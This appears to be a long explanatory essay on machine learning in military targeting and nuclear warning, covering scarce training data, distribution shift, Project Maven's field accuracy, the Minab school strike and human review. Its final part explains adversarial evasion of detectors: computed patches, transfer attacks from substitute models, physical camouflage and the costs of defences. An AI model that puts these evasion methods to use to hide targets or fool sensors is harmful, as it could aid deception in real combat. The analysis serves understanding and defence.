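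There is no public evidence that the model chose anyone for a drone strike. It looked for couriers, who are useful to an intelligence agency mainly because they lead to other people, and the analysts called their results preliminary. Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* notes that nobody outside the agency knew whether it had since refined or abandoned the method. Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* says it is unlikely that such a program picked targets alone, and more likely that analysts and commanders used its results as one source among several. It adds that without more openness about the drone program, nobody can tell how much those results influenced decisions.

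### Warning of nuclear attack

The NSA had seven positive examples, but a model for nuclear warning would have no real ones. In the only nuclear attacks in history, on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in 1945, a single aircraft dropped each bomb, and no missile-warning system existed yet. Every training example labelled "nuclear missile attack" would therefore have to come from a simulation.

Harmless cases are also hard to collect. On 26 September 1983, Soviet warning satellites indicated that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He thought a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, he did not fully trust the new system, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. He later said his decision was partly a guess. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had caused the alarm.

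The Soviet software was not a learned model, but a learned model would have been no more likely to classify this reflection correctly. The satellites had been in full service for only about a year, and nobody had recorded such an event and labelled it harmless. Developers could have added the event to the training data afterwards, but the next false alarm might have had another cause. In November 1979, US screens showed a massive Soviet attack because data from a training exercise had entered the live system. In June 1980, a faulty computer chip produced false warnings.

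The rarity of attacks makes the problem worse, because most alarms can be false even when the model seldom errs. Suppose, using invented figures, that a model judges once a minute whether an attack is under way, with a false-positive rate of one in a million. Over the 525,600 minutes in a year, that rate produces about one false alarm every two years. If the chance of a real attack is one in a thousand per year, and the model would detect 90 per cent of attacks, only about one alarm in 585 will be real. Nobody could establish the actual chance of an attack by counting past cases.

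Simulated attacks give a model plenty of positive examples but, like other synthetic data, they reflect only their makers' beliefs, here about an enemy's plans. A model trained on waves of hundreds of missiles might dismiss a small attack meant to disable command centres. An enemy who knows what the defender expects also has a reason to attack differently.

Testers can use only simulations to check whether such a model is calibrated. If it outputs a 99 per cent probability of attack, that number may still affect a decision. Feldman, Dant and Massey (2019), in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems*, write that when a warning system signals an incoming attack, people face powerful pressure to trust it and respond. They cite trust in automation as a factor in friendly-fire losses involving the Patriot air-defence system in Iraq.

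The case for learned models is stronger for smaller parts of the task. Infrared satellites detect missile tests, space launches and rockets fired in ordinary wars, as well as forest fires and sunlit clouds. These events are common enough to train a model to distinguish missiles from other heat sources, or to estimate a missile's type and where it will land. Doing this more accurately could prevent some false alarms and save officers time. A model trained on these real cases could identify a missile, but it would not determine whether the launch is part of a nuclear attack.

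Dividing the questions this way helps only if the people who receive the model's answer treat it as one piece of evidence. If doctrine requires an attack warning for every confirmed missile, the model's output in effect determines the answer to both questions.

### Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument

In *Prediction and Judgment*, an article in *International Security*, the economist Avi Goldfarb and the security scholar Jon Lindsay (2022) give a general account of which military tasks suit machine learning. They argue that machine learning makes prediction cheaper and so raises the value of the good data and clear judgement that prediction depends on. War often lacks both, so they expect people to become more important as armies use more AI.

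Their earlier essay, *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), divides a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. Prediction means filling in missing information from the available data. Judgement means determining what is valuable, such as how much worse it is to strike a family car than to let a launcher escape. The vehicle detector's score is a prediction, and choosing the threshold is a judgement. A machine can act on its own if the data is good and people can specify the judgement in advance. But if each case needs a fresh judgement, every additional prediction makes more work for people.

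The essay sorts tasks into four groups.

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Clearly defined judgement** | Machines have the advantage (logistics, administration) | Automation is risky (errors in targeting) |
| **Difficult judgement** | People and machines work together (intelligence, planning) | People have the advantage (strategy, command) |

The risky group is the most relevant here, because a machine with a clear instruction and poor data will act on its mistakes. A change of doctrine alone can move nuclear warning into this group. A state that decides in advance to launch its missiles whenever a warning reaches a certain level has defined the judgement clearly, but the data is as sparse as before. The task stays in the group where people have the advantage if the state's leaders decide what to do when a warning comes.

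One objection is that people have no more precedents to go on than machines do. Goldfarb and Lindsay accept that human judgement is poor in many ways, and cite the large literature on its failures. But people can reason about purposes, as Petrov did when he asked why anyone would start a nuclear war with five missiles. This is an advantage when past cases are missing, although one good guess does not show how large it is. Their argument draws on economics and military history, which do not measure how often people or machines are right about events this rare.

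Judgement can also become more valuable while armies use less of it. The officers who described Lavender said they spent about 20 seconds on each name. If that is true, readily available predictions did not lead to more careful judgement in that case. Goldfarb and Lindsay explain why an army should want more judgement, but commanders under pressure may not provide it.

The authors also expect that if AI becomes good at solving a problem, a clever adversary will try to change the problem. Lindsay's *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) argues that AI works best inside stable institutions, and that the complexity and uncertainty of security competition tend to frustrate ambitious automation. By this reasoning, data on an enemy's behaviour may lose its value once a model has learned from it, because the enemy then has a reason to act differently.

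### Simulation, related tasks and anomalies

Simulation is one of three main ways developers make up for missing cases, and it works best when the rules of the simulated world are known exactly. Feldman and colleagues recount that AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go, played 29 million games against itself in about 40 days. Every result was reliable because the rules of Go are complete. A missile simulator is partly reliable because it is based on physics, and engineers can correct it by comparing a simulated exhaust plume with a real missile test. They have no similar test for an enemy's plan of attack, so simulation is much more useful for training a model to recognise a missile than to recognise a war.

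Transfer learning starts with a model trained on a large, related dataset and adjusts it with a few examples of the new task. Feldman and colleagues suggest that a model which recognises vehicles for a self-driving car could learn to recognise military aircraft. Its early layers already respond to edges, wheels and shadows, so the model has less to learn from the new examples. In the launcher example, a model that could choose among 20 well-tested features, instead of 10,000 arbitrary ones, would find on average only 0.3 coincidences among seven photographs. Transfer learning is therefore a strong option when the task is to recognise a new type of vehicle.

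Transfer is weaker where the two tasks only look alike. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Prediction Machines*, a review of a book that Goldfarb co-wrote, warns against assuming that data on people driving Teslas applies equally well to soldiers driving tanks. A model may likewise learn little about a planned invasion from civil wars and border skirmishes. Developers can measure how well transfer works only by testing on real cases of the new task, and they have few of those. An adapted model may also keep the original's weaknesses, which is a particular concern if the original is public and an opponent can study it.

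Anomaly detection needs no positive cases. The model learns what normal activity looks like and flags whatever departs from it. Feldman and colleagues note that this is the only way to detect a cyberattack of a kind nobody has seen before. But the method cannot distinguish hostile events from other unusual ones. The reflection of 1983 was highly unusual, and an anomaly detector would probably have flagged it. Flagging the most unusual 0.1 per cent of 55 million phones would pick out 55,000, including those of lorry drivers, aid workers and journalists.

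A careful attacker can also avoid standing out. Intruders with Russian support spent two years inside Yahoo's network and took information on 500 million accounts before anyone stopped them. Anomaly detection is therefore most useful where a false alarm takes up only a few minutes of an analyst's time, such as when deciding which satellite image to look at next, but a flag is not a good reason to fire at something.

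## Why do models that passed their tests fail in the field?

Even a model with plenty of training cases can fail if it is used on cases unlike those it learned from. The war may have moved to another country, winter may have come, or the enemy may have changed its equipment. Such a difference between training and use is called distribution shift, where "distribution" means how often each kind of case turns up.

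### A test score is an average

A model's expected error is an average over the kinds of case it meets, weighted by how common each kind is. If kind 1 makes up a share *w*₁ of all cases and the model gets a fraction *e*₁ of them wrong, and so on for the other kinds, then

expected error = *w*₁*e*₁ + *w*₂*e*₂ + *w*₃*e*₃ + …

A model's expected error depends on its error rate for each kind of case and on how common each kind is, which varies with where and when an army uses the model. A new mix of cases can therefore raise the expected error even if the model does no worse on any single kind.

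Recall is the same kind of average, taken only over real targets. The vehicle detector from the first section found 80 of the 100 vehicles in its test. The table uses invented figures to split those 100 vehicles by surroundings and to show how the same detector would perform in a winter campaign.

| Surroundings | Vehicles in the test | Found in the test | Recall | Vehicles per 100 in the winter campaign | Expected to be found |
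|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, open ground | 80 | 70 | 87.5% | 10 | 8.75 |
| Woodland | 15 | 9 | 60% | 30 | 18 |
| Snow | 5 | 1 | 20% | 60 | 12 |
| All | 100 | 80 | 80% | 100 | 38.75 |

Recall falls from 80 to about 39 per cent. An army that kept only the overall test result would have had no warning of this. Even with the breakdown, it would have had only five photographs from which to judge the model in snow.

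If the test had contained no snow, its results would be consistent with any recall in snow from 0 to 100 per cent, so recall in the winter campaign could be anywhere from about 27 to 87 per cent. Adding more summer photographs to the test would not narrow this range. The usual margin of error does not account for this uncertainty, because it is calculated on the assumption that the test and the field have the same mix of conditions.

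Brown and colleagues likewise argue that testers can only estimate a model's error across all the inputs it will receive, not compute it from a fixed set of samples, and that the bias from misjudging the mix of inputs is hard to quantify. They therefore want testers to tell operators which conditions the test covered, so that operators know where to expect the score to hold.

### Changes in inputs, base rate and meaning

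Sometimes only the inputs change. For example, snow or a new camera can make tanks look different in photographs. Even small changes can cause failures, and Brown and colleagues note that many models do much worse on slightly blurred images. The old labels are still correct, so developers can usually repair the model by adding labelled photographs from the new conditions to the training data.

The base rate can also change while targets and non-targets look the same as before. Recall and the false-positive rate then hold steady, but precision changes, as the previous section showed. The model's confidence scores become wrong too. If a score was well calibrated in the test, its correct value in the field follows from

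corrected odds = stated odds × (odds of a target in the field ÷ odds of a target in the test)

where odds are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is not. A score of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1. If one photograph in ten showed a vehicle in the test and only one in a hundred does in the field, the corrected odds are 4 to 11, which is a chance of about 27 per cent. Nobody has to retrain the model to make this correction, but someone has to know the new base rate, and in a war that is often a guess.

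A model is harder to repair when the same images come to mean something different. Suppose that 2 in every 100 white pick-up trucks in the training photographs carried fighters. A well-fitted model gives such a truck a score of about 0.02. The enemy then switches from armoured vehicles, which drones find too easily, to the same white pick-ups, until 40 in every 100 carry fighters. The trucks look the same in photographs, so the model still gives each one about 0.02 and misses every one that carries fighters.

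The old labels are now misleading, so developers need new ones, but even those may not be enough. If nothing in a photograph distinguishes the two groups of trucks, the best possible model gives every white pick-up a score of 0.4. With a threshold below 0.4, it flags 60 civilian trucks for every 40 military ones, and with a higher threshold it flags none. The army then needs another source of evidence, such as intercepted radio traffic or longer observation of where the trucks go.

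### Accidental cues

A model can also fail because it learned to recognise something that appeared alongside the target in the training data. Suppose that 95 per cent of the training photographs with vehicles also show fresh tracks in the mud, and that 5 per cent of those without vehicles show tracks left by tractors. A model that responded only to the tracks would have a recall of 95 per cent and a false-positive rate of 5 per cent. Those figures are better than the vehicle detector's at a threshold of 0.5, although this model has learned nothing about vehicles. It would find almost no vehicles on tarmac or frozen ground, where they leave no tracks.

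An independent test set from the same muddy training area would not expose the fault, because the tracks would be there too. Testers have to separate the cue from the target, for example by photographing tanks on tarmac and tracks without tanks. Developers can look for the problem earlier with a form of cross-validation that Brown and colleagues mention, which holds out a whole category of the data instead of a random part. If a model trained on every site but one does badly on the missing site, it has probably learned something particular to the others.

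Project Maven's models may have had this weakness. According to *Point, click, destroy*, a review of a 2026 book about the project, they struggled in Ukraine with snow and with Russian tanks whose turrets had been blown off. Missing a wreck does little harm in itself, but it suggests that the models depended heavily on the turret to recognize tanks. The review does not describe a test of whether they did.

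### The Air Force trial and false confidence

A US Air Force trial suggests that operators cannot count on a model's confidence to fall when it meets something unfamiliar. Conditions therefore matter more, because operators may not know when to distrust the model. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports remarks about the trial by Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence official. Air & Space Forces Magazine carried the story in December 2021, so the model is old by the field's standards.

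The experimental model first had to find one surface-to-surface missile in data from a sensor that viewed it at a slant. It then had to find several missiles in data from another sensor, which viewed them from almost directly above. Simpson said the model was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" on the new data, while its stated confidence was 90 percent. He blamed the training data and did not think the Air Force should give up on such models.

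The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so the trial cannot show which change caused the failure. Simpson gave his figures in a talk, without a sample size or a definition of "accurate". Defense One reports only that the model "performed well" under the original conditions. The 90 per cent in its headline is the model's confidence, not a measured success rate.

Testers can measure calibration with a single number. They group a model's answers by confidence, take the gap in each group between the average confidence and the share of correct answers, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. A well-calibrated model scores close to zero. If Simpson's two figures describe the same set of answers, the gap in the Air Force trial was 65 percentage points. Operators would have expected 100 mistakes in 1,000 detections at 90 per cent confidence, but there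 would have been 750.

A model can be confidently wrong about unfamiliar pictures because training penalises confident mistakes only on the training photographs. Nothing in training lowers the score for a picture unlike all of them, so if none was taken from above, the model may give a view from above a score of 0.9 as easily as 0.1. Developers can rescale the scores to match how often the model is right on photographs they have set aside, but if those photographs come from the old conditions, the rescaling fits only those conditions.

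False confidence also undermines a common way of saving labour, which is to check only low-confidence detections. If a commander told analysts to check only detections with a confidence below 80 per cent, most of the mistakes made by a model like the one in the trial would go unchecked.

### Maven's accuracy in desert and snow

More is known about Project Maven than about most military recognition systems, although nearly all of it comes from journalists. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book on the project, describes its first use in Somalia, where special operators found the software useless and disconnected it. The software later helped at times, and during one raid it detected a person hiding in bushes whom the human screeners had missed. Even so, more than half of its detections were wrong.

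When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps helped set up a targeting cell to support the Ukrainians. In the podcast *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson says that the models were not adapted to Ukraine, snow or tanks. The team gathered more satellite images, including some of the long column of Russian tanks heading for Kyiv, and had the models retrained overnight. By May, according to Kraus, the corps was regularly passing possible targets to Ukraine, and on its busiest day it sent 267.

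This is good evidence that developers can quickly adapt a model to changed inputs when new examples are plentiful and easy to label. A column of tanks on a road to Kyiv provides many examples, and it is clear whose tanks they are. However, the figure of 267 possible targets measures output, not how many of the targets were real.

The best-known accuracy figures come from a 2024 Bloomberg report. According to Nordot's summary, soldiers correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time, while Maven did so about 60 per cent of the time, and only 30 per cent in snow. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, another summary of the same report, adds that the training data emphasised deserts and that the success rate dropped in other environments. This fits the explanation that the models were trained on the wrong mix of data. The low figure for snow also suggests that the hurried retraining of 2022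 had not solved the snow problem, unless the later tests used other models.

Neither summary reports how many images the tests used or how many false alarms the soldiers and the models raised. They also give no figure for how well soldiers performed in snow, which makes tanks harder for people to see too. So it is unclear how much of the drop was specific to the models.

These figures are two years old and describe Maven's recognition models, not the Maven Smart System, the separate platform that displays their detections. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that by all accounts the platform has improved dramatically since exercises in 2023 and 2024. The explainer's main evidence is that about 20 people in those exercises matched the performance of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 in the Iraq war. It also says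 the platform can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor", but gives no error rates to support this.

Moving a model to a new sensor has been difficult too. Manson says the project took algorithms that looked for objects such as tanks in satellite images and adapted them to run on drones and look for Chinese warships. After training on a large amount of data from the region, they could sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer. She blames the disappointing results partly on late deliveries and disputes between organisations.

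Some planners told her that they would accept weaker recognition at sea. They argued that once civilian ships had been given time to leave an area, nearly everything left in it would be hostile, so they were in effect relying on a high base rate of hostile targets. A model with weaker recognition would put a fishing crew in great danger if the crew had not heard the warning or could not leave in time.

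### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, Tomahawk cruise missiles hit Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. Airwars (2026), which tracks civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, the vast majority of them children. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reports that at least 123 children died, fewer than the 168 that Iranian state media reported. The United States attacked on the basis of out-of-date information while using AI heavily to prepare targets.

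In October the Pentagon said its investigation was continuing, while unnamed sources told the newspaper that officials planned to withhold the report until after the November elections. The public's knowledge of the findings therefore comes from unnamed officials, and much of it from a Bloomberg investigation that other outlets have summarised.

The building's history is well documented, because anyone can check old commercial satellite images. It once stood inside a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites an Amnesty International analysis of the images, which dates the wall between the building and the compound to between 2013 and 2016. The New York Times (2026) found that workers had also removed the watchtowers, opened three public entrances, marked out a sports field and painted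 the walls blue and pink.

The US records were out of date. According to people briefed on the preliminary findings, the Defense Intelligence Agency's coding still labelled the building a military target when Central Command received it. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, summarising Bloomberg, reports that an analyst had noted changes at the site in 2019, but in a system separate from the main targeting database. It also repeats an earlier finding that targeting officials used imagery about seven years old that did not show the school. This finding is hard to reconcile with commercial images from 2018 that show a football pitch, unless the military's image was older or less clear.

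Accounts differ over whether software gave a warning. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites three CNN sources who said that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored repeated warnings for "expediency". Bloomberg's sources said that some Central Command staff had relied too heavily on the Maven Smart System and expected it to detect outdated or conflicting intelligence. The software may never have had such a check. The two accounts may also concern different software or different people.

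According to The Free Press Journal, Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the data in Maven or for finding faults in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software had caused the strike. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* also says there is no evidence that Maven malfunctioned or decided by itself to attack the school. It remains unknown whether any model ranked the building as a target or examined a recent image of it. AI may still have contributed indirectly. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that Maven helped cut much of the work on target lists from hours to minutes, and that the Pentagon had reduced its civilian-protection staff, none of whom reviewed the site.

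On this evidence, the known fault is a stale target database, and a better vehicle detector would not have corrected its entry for Minab. Each entry records one fact about one place, so when the place changes, an analyst can correct the entry without affecting any other. A stale model has a learned rule that no longer fits, so it can make the same mistake wherever similar cases occur. Nobody can find that fault by reading the model's weights, and repairing it requires new labelled examples and usually retraining.

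But one fault can cause the other. If developers use old database entries as labels, a model may learn to mistake walled playgrounds for barracks, and a test based on the same entries will count those answers as correct. A program that takes the database as an input will also pass on the database's mistakes, even if the program itself works well.

Checking for either fault means comparing a database entry with a recent image or report on the site, or testing a model on recent cases whose answers someone has confirmed. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon adviser on targeting, told The Intercept (2026) that reliance on outdated imagery was common, but that the first image and intelligence on a possible target were "just the start" of the work. Software could help with these checks. According to an unnamed source, Palantir has since added tools to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target,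 and they have already found some anomalies. Nobody has published how many anomalies the tools miss.

### Can a human operator catch the errors?

Having a person approve every target is the usual reply to these problems, but how much it helps depends on how many of the model's mistakes that person rejects. If a system proposes 1,000 targets and 200 are wrong, a reviewer who catches 70 per cent of the mistakes leaves 60, while one who catches 10 per cent leaves 180. The soldiers' score of 84 per cent against Maven's 60 suggests that people have the skill to catch many errors, but it does not show how well they do when they see the model's answer first and have seconds to agree or disagree.

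Automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's recommendation, could make reviewers catch fewer mistakes than their skill would allow. Accounts of military use suggest that this is a real danger, but they don't establish how often it happens. Kraus quotes an officer who described agreeing with the algorithm's conclusions in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." This is worrying, but it doesn't prove that the officer was wrong to accept them. According to GZERO Media (2026), Manson also argues that targeting now moves so fast that the ability to verify or cross-check is eroding. In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

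Supporters of Maven reply that people make terrible mistakes on their own. One member of its team told Manson that he saw US forces fire on their own side in 2011, and that an algorithm would never have taken that shot. He may be right about that shot, and the person in the bushes in Somalia shows that a model can detect what people miss. A model and a reviewer can therefore do better together than either alone if they tend to make different mistakes.

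People will tend to make the same mistakes as a model if they use the same evidence. An officer who sees only a seven-year-old image and a database entry that reads "military" has little reason to object, however careful he is. Lyngaas quotes Gary Corn, a former Pentagon lawyer, who says that people, like AI, are only as good as the data they can draw on. More time would help the officer only if he used it to look for new evidence, such as an image from last week.

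A command can test its reviewers by mixing targets it knows are wrong into the real proposals in an exercise and counting how many of them the reviewers reject. Some of these wrong targets should have high confidence scores and some should rest on outdated records, since reviewers are most likely to approve those.

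## How can an opponent deceive a trained model?

Snow lowers a model's recall by accident, but an opponent can search for a change that lowers it on purpose. Evasion means altering a finished model's inputs so that it gives a wrong answer. It leaves the model itself unchanged, unlike tampering with the training data or the weights. An army could use evasion to hide its tanks from a detector, or to make the detector flag worthless objects so that the other side wastes missiles on them.

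### How a small change crosses a boundary

A model with a threshold divides all possible inputs into regions. The vehicle detector flags only the photographs on one side of a boundary. Training places that boundary wherever doing so lowers the loss, which may be very close to a photograph in which anyone would see a tank.

Suppose that a detector uses only two features, each measured from 0 to 1: the sharpness of an object's edges, *a*, and its contrast with the ground, *b*. It computes

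*z* = 6*a* + 2*b* − 4

and turns *z* into a score, 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)), which is above 0.5 whenever *z* is above zero. A tank with *a* = 0.6 and *b* = 0.5 has a *z* of 0.6 and a score of 0.65, so the detector flags it. An opponent who can change each feature by at most 0.1 lowers both. Then *z* is −0.2, the score is 0.45, and the detector passes over the tank. The direction of the change matters as much as its size. Lowering *a* by 0.1 and raising *b* by 0.1 leaves *z* at 0.2, and the detector still flags the tank.

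Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, a study of car detection from above, state the opponent's problem in general form:

maximise *L*(*f*(*x* + *δ*), *y*) over all allowed changes *δ*

Here *x* is the original picture, *y* its correct label, *f* the model and *L* the loss. Developers lower the loss by adjusting the weights, while the opponent raises it by changing only the picture. The allowed changes might be those that alter no pixel by more than 1 per cent, or those that fit on the roof of a car.

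A photograph has far more than two features, which helps the opponent. Suppose a simple model adds up 10,000 pixels, each with a weight of 0.04 or −0.04, and the opponent changes every pixel by 1 per cent of its brightness range. If every change lowers *z*, the total drop is 10,000 × 0.04 × 0.01 = 4, which reduces a score of 0.90 to 0.14. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move *z* by only 0.04, so the score stays at about 0.90. A person would see the same picture each time. Deep networks are more complicated, but a common explanation of why such changes can fool them is that many tiny effects add up.

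### What the opponent needs to know

An opponent with a copy of the model can calculate which changes to a picture most increase the model's error. Without a copy, the opponent may still be able to submit pictures and record the answers, or watch which of its vehicles the other side attacks. Watching is slow, and the results are ambiguous because a vehicle can survive for many reasons unrelated to the model.

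The opponent can also design a deception against a substitute model and hope that it works on the real one. This often succeeds, because models trained for the same task on similar pictures tend to learn similar patterns and so draw similar boundaries between categories. The models are most alike when both are adapted from the same public pretrained model. Feldman and colleagues point out that this kind of adaptation, called transfer learning, changes only a small part of a network. Because one deception may work against every weapon that uses a version of the same pretrained model, they recommend developing several different models for the same task.

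Wang and colleagues measured how well a patch designed to deceive one detector works against another. They adapted a public detector to one street, where it detected cars with an average confidence of 0.96. A patch designed against the original detector lowered this to 0.36, and one designed against the adapted detector lowered it to 0.14. An opponent could therefore get nearly three-quarters of the effect without access to the adapted model. A patch made for the older detector was less effective against a much smaller detector of a newer design, lowering its average confidence only from 0.66 to 0.55, still above the usual threshold of 0.5. Keeping a model secret therefore protects it better if it is not closely related to a public one.

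### From altered files to painted vehicles

Digital evasion alters the pixels after the camera has recorded them. It requires access to the data link or the computer, and an opponent with that access could often do something simpler, such as deleting the image. Physical evasion doesn't require that access because it alters the scene the camera records, using camouflage, printed patches or decoys.

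Changes of 1 per cent per pixel would not survive printing, dust and haze, so physical patterns have to be bold. They also have to work in conditions their designer does not control. A patch of 1.2 by 0.8 metres covers only about four pixels by three in a satellite image with 30-centimetre pixels, too few to show a detailed pattern. A slanting view distorts or hides the pattern, and sun and shade change its colours. Paint that fools an ordinary camera may leave a vehicle's heat and radar echo almost unchanged.

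In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) put printed patterns on the roofs of three cars or on the ground around them. They then filmed a street from a building at a height of 40 metres and a car park from a drone at 60 metres. They had full knowledge of the detector. The table gives each parked car's average score with the pattern as a percentage of its score without one.

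| Car | Place | Position of pattern | Light | Share of score left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | Street | Roof | Shade | 20% |
| White | Street | Roof | Sun | 29% |
| White | Street | Ground | Sun | 75% |
| Grey | Street | Roof | Shade | 26% |
| Grey | Street | Roof | Sun | 25% |
| Grey | Street | Ground | Sun | 43% |
| White | Car park | Roof | Sun | 75% |
| Grey | Car park | Roof | Sun | 51% |
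| Blue | Car park | Roof | Shade | 21% |

If a car scored 0.9 without a pattern, a pattern that cut its score to 20 per cent of that, or 0.18, would make the detector miss it. If the car kept 75 per cent of its score, or 0.68, the detector would still find it. Either could happen to the white car, depending on the place, the light and where the pattern was.

In computer tests of the street scene, the pattern on the ground worked better than the one on the roof, but outdoors it worked worse. Digital results are therefore a poor guide even to which deception is stronger. Du and colleagues describe their results as evidence of a threat to satellite imagery, but a trial from 60 metres is weak evidence about a camera hundreds of kilometres away.

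It is also unclear how much of the damage comes from a pattern's careful design. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) inserted patches into photographs of the same street and measured mean average precision, a score from 0 to 100 per cent that combines precision and recall. A computed roof patch lowered the score from 56 per cent to 6 per cent, while a random pattern of the same size lowered it to 20 per cent. Simulated bad weather with no patch lowered it to 34 per cent. Woo and Lee attribute the loss mainly to the computed pattern, although the random one produced a drop of 36 points, compared with 50 for the computed one.

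Random patterns do much less harm to a detector that developers have adapted to the site. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, most of the adapted versions still detected cars carrying random patches with an average confidence of about 0.78 or more. Computed patches lowered the average confidence to 0.48 or below in every version without the new defence. A poorly adapted model may therefore fail when almost any unfamiliar object is on a car's roof, while an opponent needs a designed pattern to deceive a model adapted with good local data.

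Recent work has moved closer to military sensors, although much of it still relies on simulations and scale models. Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025), in *SAIPAS*, simulated attacks on radar target recognition using corner reflectors, metal shapes that return strong echoes. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) describes tests in a driving simulator and on 1:24 scale model cars. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) treats camouflage as photo editing and leaves out the vehicle's three-dimensional shape and changes of viewpoint. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *AdvDyn*, present an infrared patch whose heat emission the user can switch, and they predict that it would help military equipment survive on the battlefield.

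Human review gives less protection here than against false alarms. A person looking at the photograph would see a car with a strange poster on its roof. But analysts who check only the model's detections will never open that photograph, because a successful patch prevents the model from detecting the car.

### Why ordinary tests miss the risk

An ordinary test estimates how often a model will be wrong on cases like those in the test set. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, argue that this method fails against an intelligent opponent because it assumes that the data the model receives in use will follow the same distribution as the data collected during design. They studied spam filters, biometric checks and network intrusion detection, but their argument applies equally to weapons, since it requires only an opponent who can choose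 some of the inputs and wants the model to fail.

The previous section described a model's expected error as an average over kinds of case, weighted by how common each kind is. An opponent can alter those weights. If it can turn every case into the kind that the model handles worst, the average becomes a maximum:

error under attack = the largest of *e*₁, *e*₂, *e*₃, … among the kinds of case that the opponent can produce

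A detector that misses 1 per cent of vehicles in a test on a million ordinary photographs may still miss every vehicle that carries a particular pattern. Testing it on more ordinary photographs would not reveal this weakness.

Adding known attacks to the test set helps only for a while. Biggio and colleagues describe an arms race in which the designer retrains the model on the latest attack and the opponent then studies the new defences. They want developers to simulate likely attacks before fielding a model, and to state each time what they assume the opponent wants, knows and can alter. A result such as "recall stays above 70 per cent under attack" is hard to interpret without those assumptions.

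### What the defences cost

The most direct defence is adversarial training, which adds attacked examples to the training data. At each step the training program searches for the allowed change that most raises the loss, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the changed picture:

minimise, over the weights, the average of the largest loss that an allowed change can cause

If each search takes ten steps, training takes roughly ten times as much computing. It can also make the model worse on ordinary pictures. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which accuracy fell by up to 20 per cent, and their own attempts to fine-tune a detector this way were unstable and gave bad results. The training prepares the model only for the kinds of change its developers allowed in the search.

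Their alternative, ARMOR, avoids the search. It blacks out the background in some training pictures and puts random patches on the cars, using the boxes labellers have already drawn around them. Against a patch designed with knowledge of the defence, the model's average confidence was 0.62, compared with 0.30 or less for the other methods they tested. With printed patches on real cars it was 0.75, against 0.38 for ordinary fine-tuning, though the designer of those patches had not taken ARMOR into account. In blurred footage without any patch, ARMOR lowered confidence from 0.95 to 0.65. The results are promising but narrow, because the main digital test used only 63 pictures of one street.

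Some methods offer a mathematical guarantee for changes up to a stated size. In the two-feature example, altering each feature by at most *ε* can lower *z* by at most 8*ε*. The tank's *z* is 0.6, so no change smaller than 0.075 per feature can hide it. Large networks are too complex for such a simple calculation, but one alternative is randomised smoothing, which runs the model on many noisy copies of a picture and combines the answers. This can guarantee that the combined answer will not change within a certain distance of the original picture.

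Wang and colleagues call the method impractical for detection because it needs thousands of runs per frame. At 25 frames a second, even 1,000 runs per frame would mean 25,000 runs a second. The method's guarantee covers only small changes across the picture, so it does not cover a patch, which makes a large change in one place, or a tarpaulin thrown over the tank. In their test, even a random patch reduced the smoothed detector's average confidence to 0.46.

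Combining sensors forces an opponent to alter an object's heat, shape or radar echo as well as its colour. *Talk Proposal* (2019) reports that depth measurements might offer some protection in a driving simulator when an object has a distinctive shape, because an opponent would also have to change that shape. But designers of deceptions have begun to target several sensors at once. *Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space* (2026) reports patches that look like rust or dried mud and still work against both visible and infrared detection.

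The benefit also depends on how the system combines the answers. Suppose a deception defeats the camera in 80 per cent of cases and the infrared sensor in 50 per cent, independently. A system that raises an alarm when either sensor detects a vehicle will miss the vehicle in 40 per cent of cases. A system that requires both to agree will miss it in 90 per cent, because the opponent has to fool only one. But requiring agreement reduces false alarms when targets are rare, so a force that accepts either sensor's alarm to protect against evasion must deal with more false ones.

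Testers have to attack any defence with full knowledge of how it works. Otherwise a good result may show only that they used an attack made for something else. Wang and colleagues tried several variations on their attack, and one of them lowered ARMOR's average confidence from 0.62 to 0.48, just under the usual threshold. A red team, a group that plays the opponent in a test, can prove that a model is vulnerable but not that it is safe, because a stronger attack may exist.

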